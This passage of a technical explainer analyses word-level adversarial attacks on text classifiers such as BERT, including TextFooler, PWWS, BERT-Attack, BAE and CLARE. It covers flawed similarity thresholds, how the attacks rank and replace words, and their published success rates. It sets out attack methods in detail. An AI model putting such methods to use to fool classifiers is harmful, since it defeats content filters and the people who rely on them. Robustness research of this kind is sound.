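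The recipe also applies the threshold during the search, so the attack can try another replacement if one scores too low. In the original paper's procedure, the attack on that text fails instead. Success rates from the two therefore aren't directly comparable, even at the same threshold.

### The missing division by π

TextFooler's sentence threshold appears in TextAttack's recipe as 0.840845057. This number isn't a cosine. It belongs to a scale called angular similarity, which TextAttack computes from the angle θ between the two sentence vectors, measured in radians:

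angular similarity = 1 − θ/π, where θ = arccos(cosine similarity)

The scale runs from 0 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues write that they use the cosine, but according to TextAttack's developers, the released code uses the angle and requires a similarity of at least 0.5. On this scale, that threshold would allow any angle up to π/2, so every pair of texts with a cosine of 0 or more would pass.

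However, the code doesn't divide the angle by π. It computes 1 − θ, and so the condition becomes

1 − θ ≥ 0.5, or θ ≤ 0.5

Half a radian is about 29 degrees, and its cosine is 0.878. To get the same limit with the correct formula, TextAttack uses a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π = 0.8408. Omitting the division by π made TextFooler's check much stricter than the correct formula would have been with a threshold of 0.5.

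The different scales have caused confusion. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* describes TextFooler's sentence threshold of 0.5 as lower than the 0.8 of TextBugger, an attack that also misspells words. As a cosine, TextFooler's threshold is 0.878, which is higher than TextBugger's 0.8.

BAE's code is based on TextFooler's and, according to TextAttack, has the same error. With the published threshold of 0.8, the condition 1 − θ ≥ 0.8 allows an angle of only 0.2 radians, a cosine of 0.98. TextAttack's developers converted this to the angular scale in the same way as before and got 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936. But their recipe then applies 0.936 as a plain cosine, which allows 0.36 radians. BAE's sentence threshold thus exists in three versions:

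- The paper's cosine of 0.8 allows an angle of 0.64 radians.
- The authors' code, as TextAttack describes it, allows 0.2 radians.
- TextAttack's recipe allows 0.36 radians.

Hauser and colleagues ran their experiments with TextAttack, so their results for BAE are for the 0.936 version.

A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its scale. TextAttack's USE constraint defaults to 0.8 on the angular scale, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.81, but the scales diverge at higher values. A threshold of 0.98 allows an angle of up to 0.20 radians between embeddings if it is a cosine, but only 0.06 if it is an angular similarity.

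### Which texts the sentence check compares

Even with the right scale, a threshold of 0.878 doesn't guarantee that the final text is at least that similar to the original. TextFooler usually changes several words, one at a time, and checks each change separately. Three details of this procedure weaken the constraint.

The check covers only a 15-word window consisting of the new word and seven words on either side. For a single replacement in a long text, this is stricter than comparing the whole texts, because one word is a fifteenth of the window but a tiny share of the text, so it affects the windowed score far more. However, no check covers the whole text. If an attack changes thirteen words spread over a long review, the check compares thirteen short windows and never scores the combined effect of the changes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* encodes the entire text instead, because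 USE was trained on full inputs.

Short texts can escape the check completely. TextAttack lets a recipe assign a similarity of 1 to any text shorter than the window, and its TextFooler and BAE recipes both do so. "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" has ten words, so the TextFooler recipe would accept any replacement in it that passes the other filters. This rule seems to go back to the original attacks. The BAE team told TextAttack's developers that it had kept most of TextFooler's settings, including a threshold of 0.1 for short inputs, which accepts almost everything.

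If TextFooler's own code does the same, that may explain an odd result that Jin and colleagues reported. When they attacked BERT on SNLI, where sentences average 8 words, the average similarity between original and altered texts was 0.45 with the sentence check and 0.44 without it. They suggest that USE is less sensitive to changes in short sentences, but the check may hardly have been active. An average of 0.45 is too low for TextFooler's limit whether the score is a cosine (an angle of 1.1 radians) or 1 − θ (an angle of 0.55 radians).

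The third detail is which text each new version is compared with. TextAttack's recipe for TextFooler uses the previous version, not the original. Jin and colleagues' paper is inconsistent. Its prose describes a comparison with the source text, while its pseudocode uses the text as altered so far. Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing with the original and BAE with the previous version, the reverse of TextAttack's recipes. BAE's authors confirmed by email that their code uses the previous version and said they had kept this setting from TextFooler, which supports the pseudocode. They suggested comparing with the original as an improvement, and TextAttack adopted that for its BAE recipe.

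Comparing with the previous version lets small changes accumulate. Suppose an attack replaces three words in the same 15-word stretch, and each step turns the stretch's vector by the full 0.5 radians that TextFooler allows. The angle between the first vector and the last can't exceed the sum of the steps:

θ_total ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 radians, and cos(1.5) = 0.07

Each step has a cosine of 0.878 and passes, but the result may have a cosine of only 0.07 with the original, which is too low even for BERT-Attack's recipe. Three changes in one window are not unusual. TextFooler changed 23% of the words on average in the AG News items that Chiang and Lee examined, or three to four in every fifteen.

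This is a worst case, since every step would have to turn the vector by the maximum allowed angle and in the same direction. If each turn were at right angles to the earlier ones, the cosines would multiply to 0.878³, or 0.68. The calculation also assumes that every check covers the same text, although in practice the window moves to each newly changed word. The actual drift is therefore probably smaller, but comparing each version with the previous one doesn't guarantee this.

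### Other measures and recent attacks

USE reduces each text to a single vector and compares the vectors. BERTScore, which researchers developed to evaluate generated text such as machine translations, compares every token of one text with every token of the other. Its token vectors depend on context, like those inside BERT. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* found USE to be the more reliable constraint in its tests, although comparing tokens seems well suited to attacks that replace words one for one, since these leave most tokens in place. BERTScore tends to give lower scores than USE, so a threshold of 0.8 for USE might correspond to about 0.5 for BERTScore.

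Another option is a sentence encoder trained to detect small differences. Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders were not trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, as an original sentence and its word-level attack do. They recommend encoders that can distinguish such sentences, such as DiffCSE (2022).

An attack could also prompt a large language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. This would test meaning more directly than the angle between two vectors does, and the judge could take the task into account, for example by checking whether a review still recommends the film. But it would take a lot of computation. Of TextFooler's 166 queries per MR sentence, about 20 rank the words, and nearly all the others test replacements that have already passed the similarity check. If a judge replaced USE, the attack would therefore have to call it at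 least about 145 times per sentence. The judge could also be wrong, and the attack would then exploit its mistakes as well as the classifier's.

Recent attacks still rely largely on the older tools. The 2025 attack with dynamic outputs and Bethany and colleagues' 2026 attack on fact-checkers both set a minimum similarity. VIWHard, also from 2025, gets its replacement words from a masked language model.

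*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) considers 50 counter-fitted neighbours as replacements for each word, as TextFooler did in 2019. Its attacker has only hard-label access and so can't see which replacement lowers the classifier's confidence most. PivotAttack therefore picks the one that keeps the sentence vector closest to the original's. It sets no minimum similarity, so it takes the best candidate even if all 50 are poor.

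What limits PivotAttack is a cap on the share of changed words, which depends on the query budget:

h = min(h_max, h_base + B_rm / L)

Here L is the number of words in the text, B_rm the number of queries left, h_base a starting value of 0.1, and h_max a fixed maximum. With 50 queries left and a text of 20 words, the second term is 0.1 + 2.5 = 2.6, or 260% of the words, so h_max sets the cap. The second term lowers the cap below h_max only when almost no queries are left or the text is long.

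Liang and colleagues use USE and LanguageTool only to evaluate the finished texts. On Yelp reviews, PivotAttack's texts had an average USE similarity of 99.5%, compared with 99.3% to 99.4% for five rival attacks. The reviews average 133 words, and the attacks changed between 1% and 3.4% of them. So few changes barely affect a score for the whole text, even if the new words mean something different from the old ones.

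## How TextFooler ranks and replaces words

TextFooler ranks the words of a text by how strongly the target model's prediction depends on them, then replaces them in that order until the prediction changes. When Jin and colleagues introduced it in 2019, hardly anyone had attacked BERT on text classification. Newer attack papers still use it as a baseline.

### Ranking words by deletion

TextFooler has only score-based access, so it looks for the influential words by deleting one word at a time and querying the model on the rest. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the model gives to the correct class Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the model still answers Y after the deletion, the importance of w is the drop in that probability:

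I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the answer to some other class Ȳ, the formula also adds the rise in the probability of Ȳ:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖w) − F_Ȳ(X)]

Suppose a classifier gives "The plot is thin but charming" a 0.80 probability of being positive and a 0.20 probability of being negative. Deleting "charming" lowers the positive probability to 0.35, which changes the prediction to negative. The importance of "charming" is the 0.45 drop in the positive probability plus the 0.45 rise in the negative probability, or 0.90. Deleting "plot" lowers the positive probability to 0.76, so its importance is 0.04. Deleting "thin" raises the positive probability to 0.93, so its importance is −0.13.

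With only two classes, the extra term never changes the ranking, because a deletion that flips the answer pushes the probability of the correct class below one half, which is already a larger drop than any deletion that leaves the answer unchanged can cause. With more classes, the term can change the ranking. Suppose a model correctly labels a news item as sports, with probability 0.60 for sports and 0.15 for world news. Deleting one word lowers sports to 0.40 and raises world news to 0.45, while deleting another lowers sports to 0.38 but leaves it in the lead. The second deletion causes the larger drop, 0.22 against 0.20, but the first word ranks higher because its importance also includes the 0.30 rise in world news, for a total of 0.50.

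TextFooler queries the model once for every word, including stop words such as "the", "is" and "but". It then discards the stop words, mainly to protect the grammar. In the example, this leaves "charming", "plot" and "thin", in that order.

The released code replaces a word with a placeholder for an unknown word instead of deleting it. A user on GitHub asked why, worried that BERT might split the placeholder into several tokens that affect the rest of the sentence. The person who replied had tried both methods and found no obvious difference.

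Either way, the model has to classify a damaged text. Without its last word, the example reads "The plot is thin but", which isn't a sentence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEP-Attack* that removing a word alters the context, which makes the importance scores inaccurate. Their attack still starts from deletion scores, but it then replaces more words than its limit allows and restores the original words where the replacements contributed least.

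Deletion also measures only a word's current contribution, not the effect a replacement could have. "Thin" ranks last in the example because it already counts against the film, but replacing it with a harsher word might be enough to make the model classify the review as negative.

### Choosing the replacement

TextFooler takes the most important word and collects its 50 nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors. It drops those that are too distant or have a different part of speech, and then those that lower the sentence similarity too much. It substitutes each remaining candidate into the text and queries the target model. If any candidate changes the label, TextFooler keeps the one whose text is most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct class and goes on to the next word. According to the pseudocode,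 the original word stays if no candidate lowers that probability. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the ranked list of words without changing the label.

Suppose three replacements for "charming" survive the filters. These numbers are invented too.

| Replacement | Probability of "positive" | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| pleasant | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| cute | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| quaint | 0.41 | 0.90 |

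"Cute" and "quaint" both flip the label. TextFooler returns "The plot is thin but cute" because "cute" is the more similar of the two, even though "quaint" lowers the probability further. The attack uses ten queries: one for the original text, six for the deletions and three for the candidates.

Now suppose the classifier had been more confident and all three probabilities were 0.2 higher. No candidate would flip the label, so TextFooler would choose "quaint", the least similar one, before moving on to "plot". Similarity therefore decides only the last replacement. For earlier replacements, it only filters the candidates, and TextFooler picks the remaining word that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label. On the MR film reviews, TextFooler changed about three words per text, so it picked about two of them for their effect on the classifier.

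TextFooler never revisits a word it has replaced, so an early change can remain in the final text even if later ones have made it unnecessary. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) criticizes greedy attacks in general for this. It proposes beam search instead, which develops several partly altered texts in parallel, collects several successful ones and returns the one most similar to the original.

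### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. The table shows their results for BERT, with success rates calculated from the two accuracies. "Fake" is a set of long news articles from an online contest, labeled as real or fake.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Mean USE score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
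| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| Fake | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 0.45 | 60 |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% | 88.7% | 15.2% | 0.57 | 78 |

The success rate is lowest on the Fake dataset. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real.

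The USE scores are surprisingly low for texts that are supposed to mean the same as the originals. On AG News, the average of 0.57 corresponds to an angle of 55 degrees between the two sentence vectors. TextFooler checks each replacement separately, and it replaced nine or ten words in a typical news item. Of the seven averages in the table, only the one for IMDB is above 0.8, the minimum used in BAE.

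USE scores mostly reflect how many words the attack changed. In a linear regression by Jin and colleagues, the share of words changed explained 94% of the variation in USE scores for classification and 97% for entailment. They conclude that both are useful measures of how far a text has been altered. But if the share of changed words predicts the score this well, the score may be a poor measure of whether the replacements were good. The regression seems to use dataset averages, though, so USE might still separate good replacements from bad ones within a dataset.

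BERT resisted the attack somewhat better than older networks without pre-training. On IMDB, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a convolutional network to 0.0% and that of an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, to 0.3%, with fewer changes than it needed against BERT. Jin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. SNLI is an exception, because BERT's accuracy fell to 4.0%, while that of ESIM, an older and less accurate model, fell to 5.1%.

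TextFooler also beat earlier attacks. Against InferSent, another older entailment model, it succeeded on 95.8% of SNLI pairs and changed 18.0% of the words, while the genetic attack of 2018 succeeded on 70.0% and changed 23.0%. Part of TextFooler's lead may come from the genetic attack's tighter limits on replacement words.

TextFooler needs roughly five to eight queries per word of text, so it is weak when queries are limited. When Liu and colleagues allowed it 100 queries per text against their own BERT classifiers, it succeeded on 47.1% of MR reviews but only 7.1% of IMDB reviews. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so the 100 queries run out during the ranking, before TextFooler has tried any replacements.

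### How much the ranking contributes

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues reran TextFooler, replacing words in random order. They kept the replacement step and the share of changed words the same.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | After attack, ranked words | After attack, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

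Replacing about three random words flips 21% of the MR reviews that BERT had classified correctly, while replacing three important ones flips 87%. This is good evidence that BERT's answer usually depends on a few words, and that deleting words one by one is an adequate way to find them, despite its inaccuracies. BERT's errors also can't be explained just by odd replacement words, since both versions of the attack draw replacements from the same neighbours and use the same filters.

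Models both smaller and larger than BERT also rely on a few words. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, combined the same deletion ranking with WordNet synonyms and attacked six models on 1,000 IMDB reviews. They succeeded on 99% of the reviews that DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had classified correctly, and on 98% for Llama 3, a large language model from 2024. In both cases they changed 7% of the words on average. Against DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, the attack succeeded only 70% of the time on IMDB but 95% on Yelp. The replacement step they describe sets no minimum similarity, so these rates are for a more permissive attack than TextFooler.

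Belde and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the number of queries. They first found the most influential sentence and then ranked the words inside it, which lowered the average for DistilBERT on IMDB from 425 queries to 362, with a success rate of 98%.

### PWWS: ranking by the damage a synonym does

PWWS appeared in the same year as TextFooler and takes the possible replacements into account when it ranks the words. The name stands for "probability weighted word saliency". Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, compute two quantities for each word. The saliency S is the drop in the probability of the correct class when an unknown-word symbol takes the word's place, much as in TextFooler's released code. The other quantity, ΔP\*, is the drop that the most damaging WordNet synonym causes. The score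 that determines the order is

H(wᵢ) = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔP\*ᵢ

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to 1. In the film example, suppose the saliencies equal the earlier drops: 0.45 for "charming", 0.04 for "plot" and −0.13 for "thin". Without the stop words, the weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. If the best synonyms lower the probability of "positive" by 0.39, 0.02 and 0.20, the scores are about 0.18, 0.006 and 0.05. PWWS would replace "thin" before "plot", whereas TextFooler leaves "thin" until last.

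The weights in this example differ much less than the drops do, as is typical. Saliencies are differences between probabilities, so they lie between −1 and 1, and no weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another. In practice, the order depends mostly on the synonym's effect.

PWWS chooses every substitute using the original text, then inserts the substitutes in order until the label changes. TextFooler tests each word's candidates in the text as changed by earlier replacements. PWWS also has to query the model on every synonym of every word before replacing any, while TextFooler tests candidates only for the words it reaches.

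Ren and colleagues compared several orders for replacing words on IMDB, always using the most damaging synonym for each word and not limiting the number of changes. They attacked a convolutional network whose accuracy was 86.6% before the attack.

| Order of replacement | Accuracy after the attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| From the first word to the last | 10.0% | 15.1% |
| By saliency alone | 9.6% | 14.4% |
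| PWWS | 5.5% | 3.8% |

Replacing words in the order they appear in the review succeeds nearly as often as following the ranking, but it changes four times as many words. In the ablation of TextFooler, random choice did badly partly because Jin and colleagues held the number of changes fixed. A good order seems to affect how much of the text an attack has to alter more than whether it eventually succeeds. However, Ren and colleagues didn't test BERT, and the difference was much smaller against an LSTM (4.3% of words changed in reading order, 3.4% with PWWS).

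The original PWWS also replaces names, places and numbers, using the most frequent entity of the same type that never occurs in texts of the correct class. Ren and colleagues call this a slight change in meaning. In one of their examples, the author of a scathing review "gave this movie 1/10". PWWS changed only "1/10" to "7", apparently by this rule, and the network then classified the review as positive with 90% confidence. TextAttack's version omits the entity rule because the rule needs the full dataset and its correct labels in advance.

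### Do the altered texts fool other models?

If altered texts exposed a general weakness of language models, a text that fools one model should fool others too. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving the texts that had fooled each model to the other two. In the table, WordCNN is the convolutional network and WordLSTM is the LSTM.

| Dataset | Model tested | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy on texts altered to fool another model |
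|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | 89.2% | 74.9% (WordLSTM), 84.1% (BERT) |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | 89.8% | 84.9% (WordCNN), 85.1% (BERT) |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 90.2% (WordCNN), 87.9% (WordLSTM) |
| SNLI | InferSent | 84.3% | 49.4% (ESIM), 58.2% (BERT) |
| SNLI | ESIM | 86.5% | 62.7% (InferSent), 54.6% (BERT) |
| SNLI | BERT | 89.4% | 67.7% (InferSent), 59.3% (ESIM) |

On IMDB, reviews altered to fool one model rarely fool another. BERT, for instance, is about as accurate on reviews altered to fool WordCNN as on ordinary ones. Jin and colleagues write that texts made against BERT transfer best, but their figures support this for only one of the four models that allow a comparison, ESIM. For example, WordCNN did clearly worse on texts made against WordLSTM than on those made against BERT, and InferSent did clearly worse on texts made against ESIM.

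More recent results also show weak transfer between models. Liu and colleagues tested a 2023 method that runs TextFooler on several other models, then tries the altered texts on the target. With up to ten attempts per text, it fooled BERT on 12.7% of AG News items and 37.4% of IMDB reviews.

Transfer is much stronger on SNLI, where BERT's accuracy falls to between 59% and 68%. Jin and colleagues describe this as higher transferability, but another possible explanation is that some attacks change the correct answer, as when the running kid becomes a girl. A good model should then give the new answer, but the experiment counts it as fooled. Accuracy against the old label therefore can't show whether models that agree on a new answer share a weakness or are all right.

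### Meaning and the important words

The same doubt applies to the main results, which count a changed label as a success even if readers would change theirs too.

The ranking makes this problem worse, because the words that most affect a good classifier's output tend to be the ones that matter most to readers. Without "charming", a person would also take the review for a negative one. TextFooler therefore replaces the words for which a poor synonym does the most harm. It then prefers the candidate that gives the lowest positive score, which may well be the least positive in meaning, just as "quaint" is fainter praise than "charming".

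Ren and colleagues give an example of this. A fan of bad films writes that a movie "was funny as hell", and PWWS changes "funny" to "laughable". The LSTM's prediction goes from 97% positive to 75% negative. The reviewer goes on to recommend the film highly, so the model is still wrong about the review as a whole. But the substitution has turned a compliment into something close to an insult, so the error is less serious than it looks from the scores.

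Other examples are more convincing. In one of Jin and colleagues' SNLI pairs, replacing "The child is at the beach" with "The youngster is at the shore" changes BERT's prediction. The pair's first sentence describes a child with wet hair holding a beach ball, so few readers would see a difference that matters between the two versions.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge three types of error in their altered texts:

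- **Wrong sense:** "One man shows the ransom money to the other" becomes "One man testify the ransom money to the other". To show something can mean to give evidence of it, but not in this sentence.
- **Bad grammar:** the man who "is biking" and then "is motorcycle" is their example, and they call such errors frequent in generated text.
- **Changed content:** the kid who becomes a girl.

They don't report how often each type occurs, so their list can't be used to correct the success rates.

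When an attack changes many words, one text can contain errors of all three types. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) show an altered AG News item about the Dutch cyclist Leontien Zijlaard-van Moorsel, who wept after winning an Olympic time trial. They used four attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, but don't specify which one produced this example. The attack replaced 11 of the 34 words. The "gold medal" became a "gold decorating", the "individual time trial" became "capita time experiments", and the race now takes place at the "Olimpia Clinics" on "Domingos" (Portuguese for "Sundays") instead of Wednesday. BERT labeled the original as sports with 99% confidence and the altered version as science and technology with 63%.

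A reader could probably still tell that the item is about sport, so the change may well preserve the label, and BERT's answer is a real mistake. But the change certainly alters the meaning, and nobody would think a journalist wrote the result. Zhu and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf language model, trained only to spot words that don't fit their context, could detect many such replacements without having seen an attack.

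## Attacks that take replacements from a masked language model

TextFooler and PWWS look up replacements for a word without considering its sentence, so "shows the ransom money" can become "testify the ransom money". In 2020, three research groups instead took replacements from masked language models, which should at least suggest words that fit the sentence.

A masked language model can suggest a word that fits the sentence but means the opposite of the original, like "bad" in Garg and Ramakrishnan's example "the food was good". If an attack masks "good", the model has only "the food was" to go on, which doesn't show whether the diner enjoyed the meal, so "bad" fits as well as "great". A better language model wouldn't solve this, because people often write that food was bad, and the model is trained to predict what people write. More context can help. In "the food was ___ and we will be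 back", "good" is much more likely than "bad". But attacks on sentiment classifiers target the words that carry the sentiment, and a short review may contain no other clue.

### How BERT-Attack works

BERT-Attack uses the pre-trained BERT to attack a BERT fine-tuned as a classifier. It ranks the words much as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with the mask symbol instead of deleting it. It then gives the sentence to the pre-trained BERT and takes the K most probable words at each position as candidates.

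*BERT-ATTACK* leaves the original word visible when it generates replacements, and explains why with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attack masked "cat", the model could just as well predict "dog". In pre-training, BERT had to predict some words that were still in place, so it learned to use the word at a position to help predict the answer. Its prediction therefore depends both on what fits "I like the ___" and on what resembles "cat". Leaving the words visible also saves time, since one pass through the model gives candidates for every position, while masking takes a separate pass for each word.

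Making the word visible to the model helps preserve its meaning only modestly. Chiang and Lee found that it produced more WordNet synonyms, but still fewer than one per 30 candidates on average.

BERT splits rare words into pieces, and each piece gets its own K candidates, so a word of t pieces has Kᵗ possible replacements. With K at 48, that is 2,304 for two pieces and 110,592 for three. BERT-Attack ranks these combinations by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and keeps the best K. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, so a low value indicates fluent text. Replacing split words helps the attack a little. It reduced the target model's accuracy on Yelp reviews to 5.1%, compared with 7.1% when the attack skipped those words.

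BERT-Attack removes stop words from the candidates. For sentiment tasks, it also uses a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms, because the masked language model doesn't distinguish antonyms from synonyms. *BERT-ATTACK* describes no such filter for news topics or entailment, although an antonym can easily change the correct answer in an entailment pair.

The attack then tries the candidates one at a time and stops at the first that changes the label. Stopping early saves queries, but the attack may miss the most similar successful candidate, which TextFooler would choose. If no candidate changes the label, BERT-Attack proceeds as TextFooler does.

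### Results against BERT

The table compares BERT-Attack with TextFooler, using the results that *BERT-ATTACK* reports. Each cell gives BERT-Attack's result first. For SNLI and MNLI, the attacks altered only the second sentence of each pair.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | Mean USE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% / 6.6% | 4.1% / 12.8% | 273 / 743 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
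| IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% / 13.6% | 4.4% / 6.1% | 454 / 1,134 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 10.6% / 12.5% | 15.4% / 22.0% | 213 / 357 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| Fake | 97.8% | 15.5% / 19.3% | 1.1% / 11.7% | 1,558 / 4,403 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 7.4% / 4.0% | 12.4% / 18.5% | 16 / 60 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
| MNLI | 85.1% | 7.9% / 9.6% | 8.8% / 15.2% | 19 / 78 | 0.55 / 0.57 |

BERT-Attack lowers accuracy slightly more than TextFooler on every dataset but SNLI, with far fewer word changes and queries. (The TextFooler figures for Yelp differ slightly from those Jin and colleagues reported.) SNLI has the shortest sentences, and *BERT-ATTACK* suggests that replacements chosen by context are less reasonable in very short texts. BERT-Attack is also faster, taking 16 seconds per IMDB review compared with 42 for TextFooler and 2,582 for the genetic attack of 2018.

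On Yelp, BERT-Attack changes about six words in a 157-word review and TextFooler changes about twenty, yet their average similarity scores are almost the same. If both scores were computed the same way, each of BERT-Attack's replacements must reduce similarity more, on average, than each of TextFooler's. That would be expected if BERT-Attack's replacements fit the sentence but aren't close in meaning to the words they replace.

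A larger K raises the success rate, since the attack has more words to try. USE similarity falls by less than 2% as K grows, and *BERT-ATTACK* concludes that the candidates are all reasonable and consistent with the original. But a score for a whole text changes little when a few words are replaced, so it might stay just as stable if the extra candidates were poor. *BERT-ATTACK* itself suggests that some low-scoring candidates may not be meaningful, because discarding improbable candidates on IMDB saved queries and raised accuracy under attack only from 11.4% to 12.4%.

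Much of BERT-Attack's success seems to come from its candidate replacements. On MNLI, accuracy fell to 7.9% when the attack replaced the most important words first, to 20.2% when it went in random order, and to 27.2% when it started with the least important. Even in that last case, it changed more than two thirds of the correct answers, though it had to alter 15.0% of the words, compared with 8.8% when it started with the most important.

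### Three published examples

*BERT-ATTACK* prints three altered texts and describes them as semantically consistent with the originals. In one, the attack changes "i highly recommend it" in a glowing film review to "i inordinately recommend it", and BERT's answer changes from positive to negative. "Inordinately" means "excessively", and hardly anyone would recommend a film that way, so the replacement is unnatural and doesn't fully preserve the meaning. But the reviewer also writes "this is a movie i could watch over and over again", so any reader would still call the review positive, and BERT's new answer is wrong.

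The entailment example is harder to judge. The first sentence is "Some rooms have balconies", and the second says that all of the rooms have them. The correct label is contradiction. The attack changes "Some" to "Many", and BERT predicts neutral. "Many" is a different quantity from "some", so the meaning has changed, but whether the label has changed depends on how one reads these words. In conversation, both "some rooms" and "many rooms" suggest "not all", so both pairs are contradictions. In strict logic, neither word excludes "all", so both pairs are neutral. BERT is inconsistent in treating the two pairs differently, but the prediction counted as an error is defensible.

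In the remaining example, an angry viewer asks whether a television adaptation changed the facts "to make the story more 'horrible?'", and the attack replaces "story" with "plot". The review still means the same thing, but BERT now classifies it as positive, so the method can produce convincing adversarial examples. *BERT-ATTACK* acknowledges in its conclusion that candidate replacements are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

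### BAE: replacing and inserting

Like TextFooler, BAE ranks words by deletion and uses the same rule to choose among the successful candidates. Unlike BERT-Attack, it masks each word before using BERT to generate candidates. It applies the USE check and also removes replacements that have a different part of speech from the original word and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms.

BAE can also insert words, whereas most word-level attacks only replace one word with another. It has four modes. BAE-R replaces a word, and BAE-I inserts a new one to its left or right. BAE-R/I does either of these at each position, while BAE-R+I replaces the word and then inserts another next to it. The table gives the accuracy that Garg and Ramakrishnan report for a BERT classifier after each attack. The Amazon dataset contains product reviews, and MPQA contains short phrases that express opinions. Subj contains sentences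 to classify as subjective or objective, and TREC contains questions to classify by type.

| Dataset | Before | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Yelp | 95.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
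| MPQA | 90.7% | 36.2% | 43.9% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Subj | 97.0% | 69.5% | 77.2% | 74.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| TREC | 97.6% | 42.8% | 37.2% | 32.2% | 23.6% | 20.2% |

When BAE and TextFooler both only replace words, TextFooler is stronger on every dataset except TREC, six of the seven. TextFooler also beats BAE-I on MR and Subj. BAE's advantage against BERT therefore comes mostly from inserting words. The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB test sets contain only 100 single sentences each, so a four-point gap there is a difference of four sentences, but the 13-point gap on MR is measured on more than a thousand sentences.

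BAE-R usually beat TextFooler against older networks without pre-training, but not against BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan think this is because the attacking model and the BERT classifier started from the same parameters, so words that the attacking model finds likely may have little effect on the classifier. BAE's strict similarity limit can't explain the difference, since it applied to all the target models. But BERT-Attack also uses BERT to attack BERT, and it matches or beats TextFooler on most datasets, so starting from the same parameters is at most a modest handicap.

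BAE-I inserts words and leaves the original ones in place, and it has the highest USE scores of the four modes, though human readers rank the modes differently. Some of the resulting misclassifications are plainly BERT's mistakes. BAE-R+I changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT classified this more positive version as negative. BAE-R is more likely to weaken the praise. In a restaurant review, it changed a "great" server to a "decent" one, although it also changed the "perfect" service to "outstanding".

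Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, reran BAE on BERT using the TextAttack framework. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 36.5% on MR, but only from 95.1% to 81.6% on AG News. In one film review, BAE replaced "powerful" with "short" in the phrase "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". The result is good English, and an antonym filter wouldn't reject it because "short" isn't an antonym of "powerful", but the substitution changes what the critic said.

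### CLARE: replacing, inserting and merging

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced CLARE, which appeared at a conference in 2021. CLARE can make three kinds of edit anywhere in a text:

- **Replace** masks a word and fills the gap, as when "fantastic" becomes "amazing".
- **Insert** adds a mask between two words and fills it, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend".
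- **Merge** puts one mask in place of two neighbouring words. "New York" can become "York", for instance.

For each possible edit, CLARE collects the words that have a high enough probability under the masked language model and keep the text's USE similarity above a threshold. It picks the one that most lowers the target model's probability for the correct class. It then keeps the most damaging edit at each position and applies these edits in order of damage until the label changes. Like PWWS, it scores each position by the effect of an actual edit there, while BERT-Attack and BAE score it by the effect of leaving the word out. Testing actual edits takes many queries. With 42 candidates for every replacement and insertion, a 46-word news item needs about 3,900, not counting merges.

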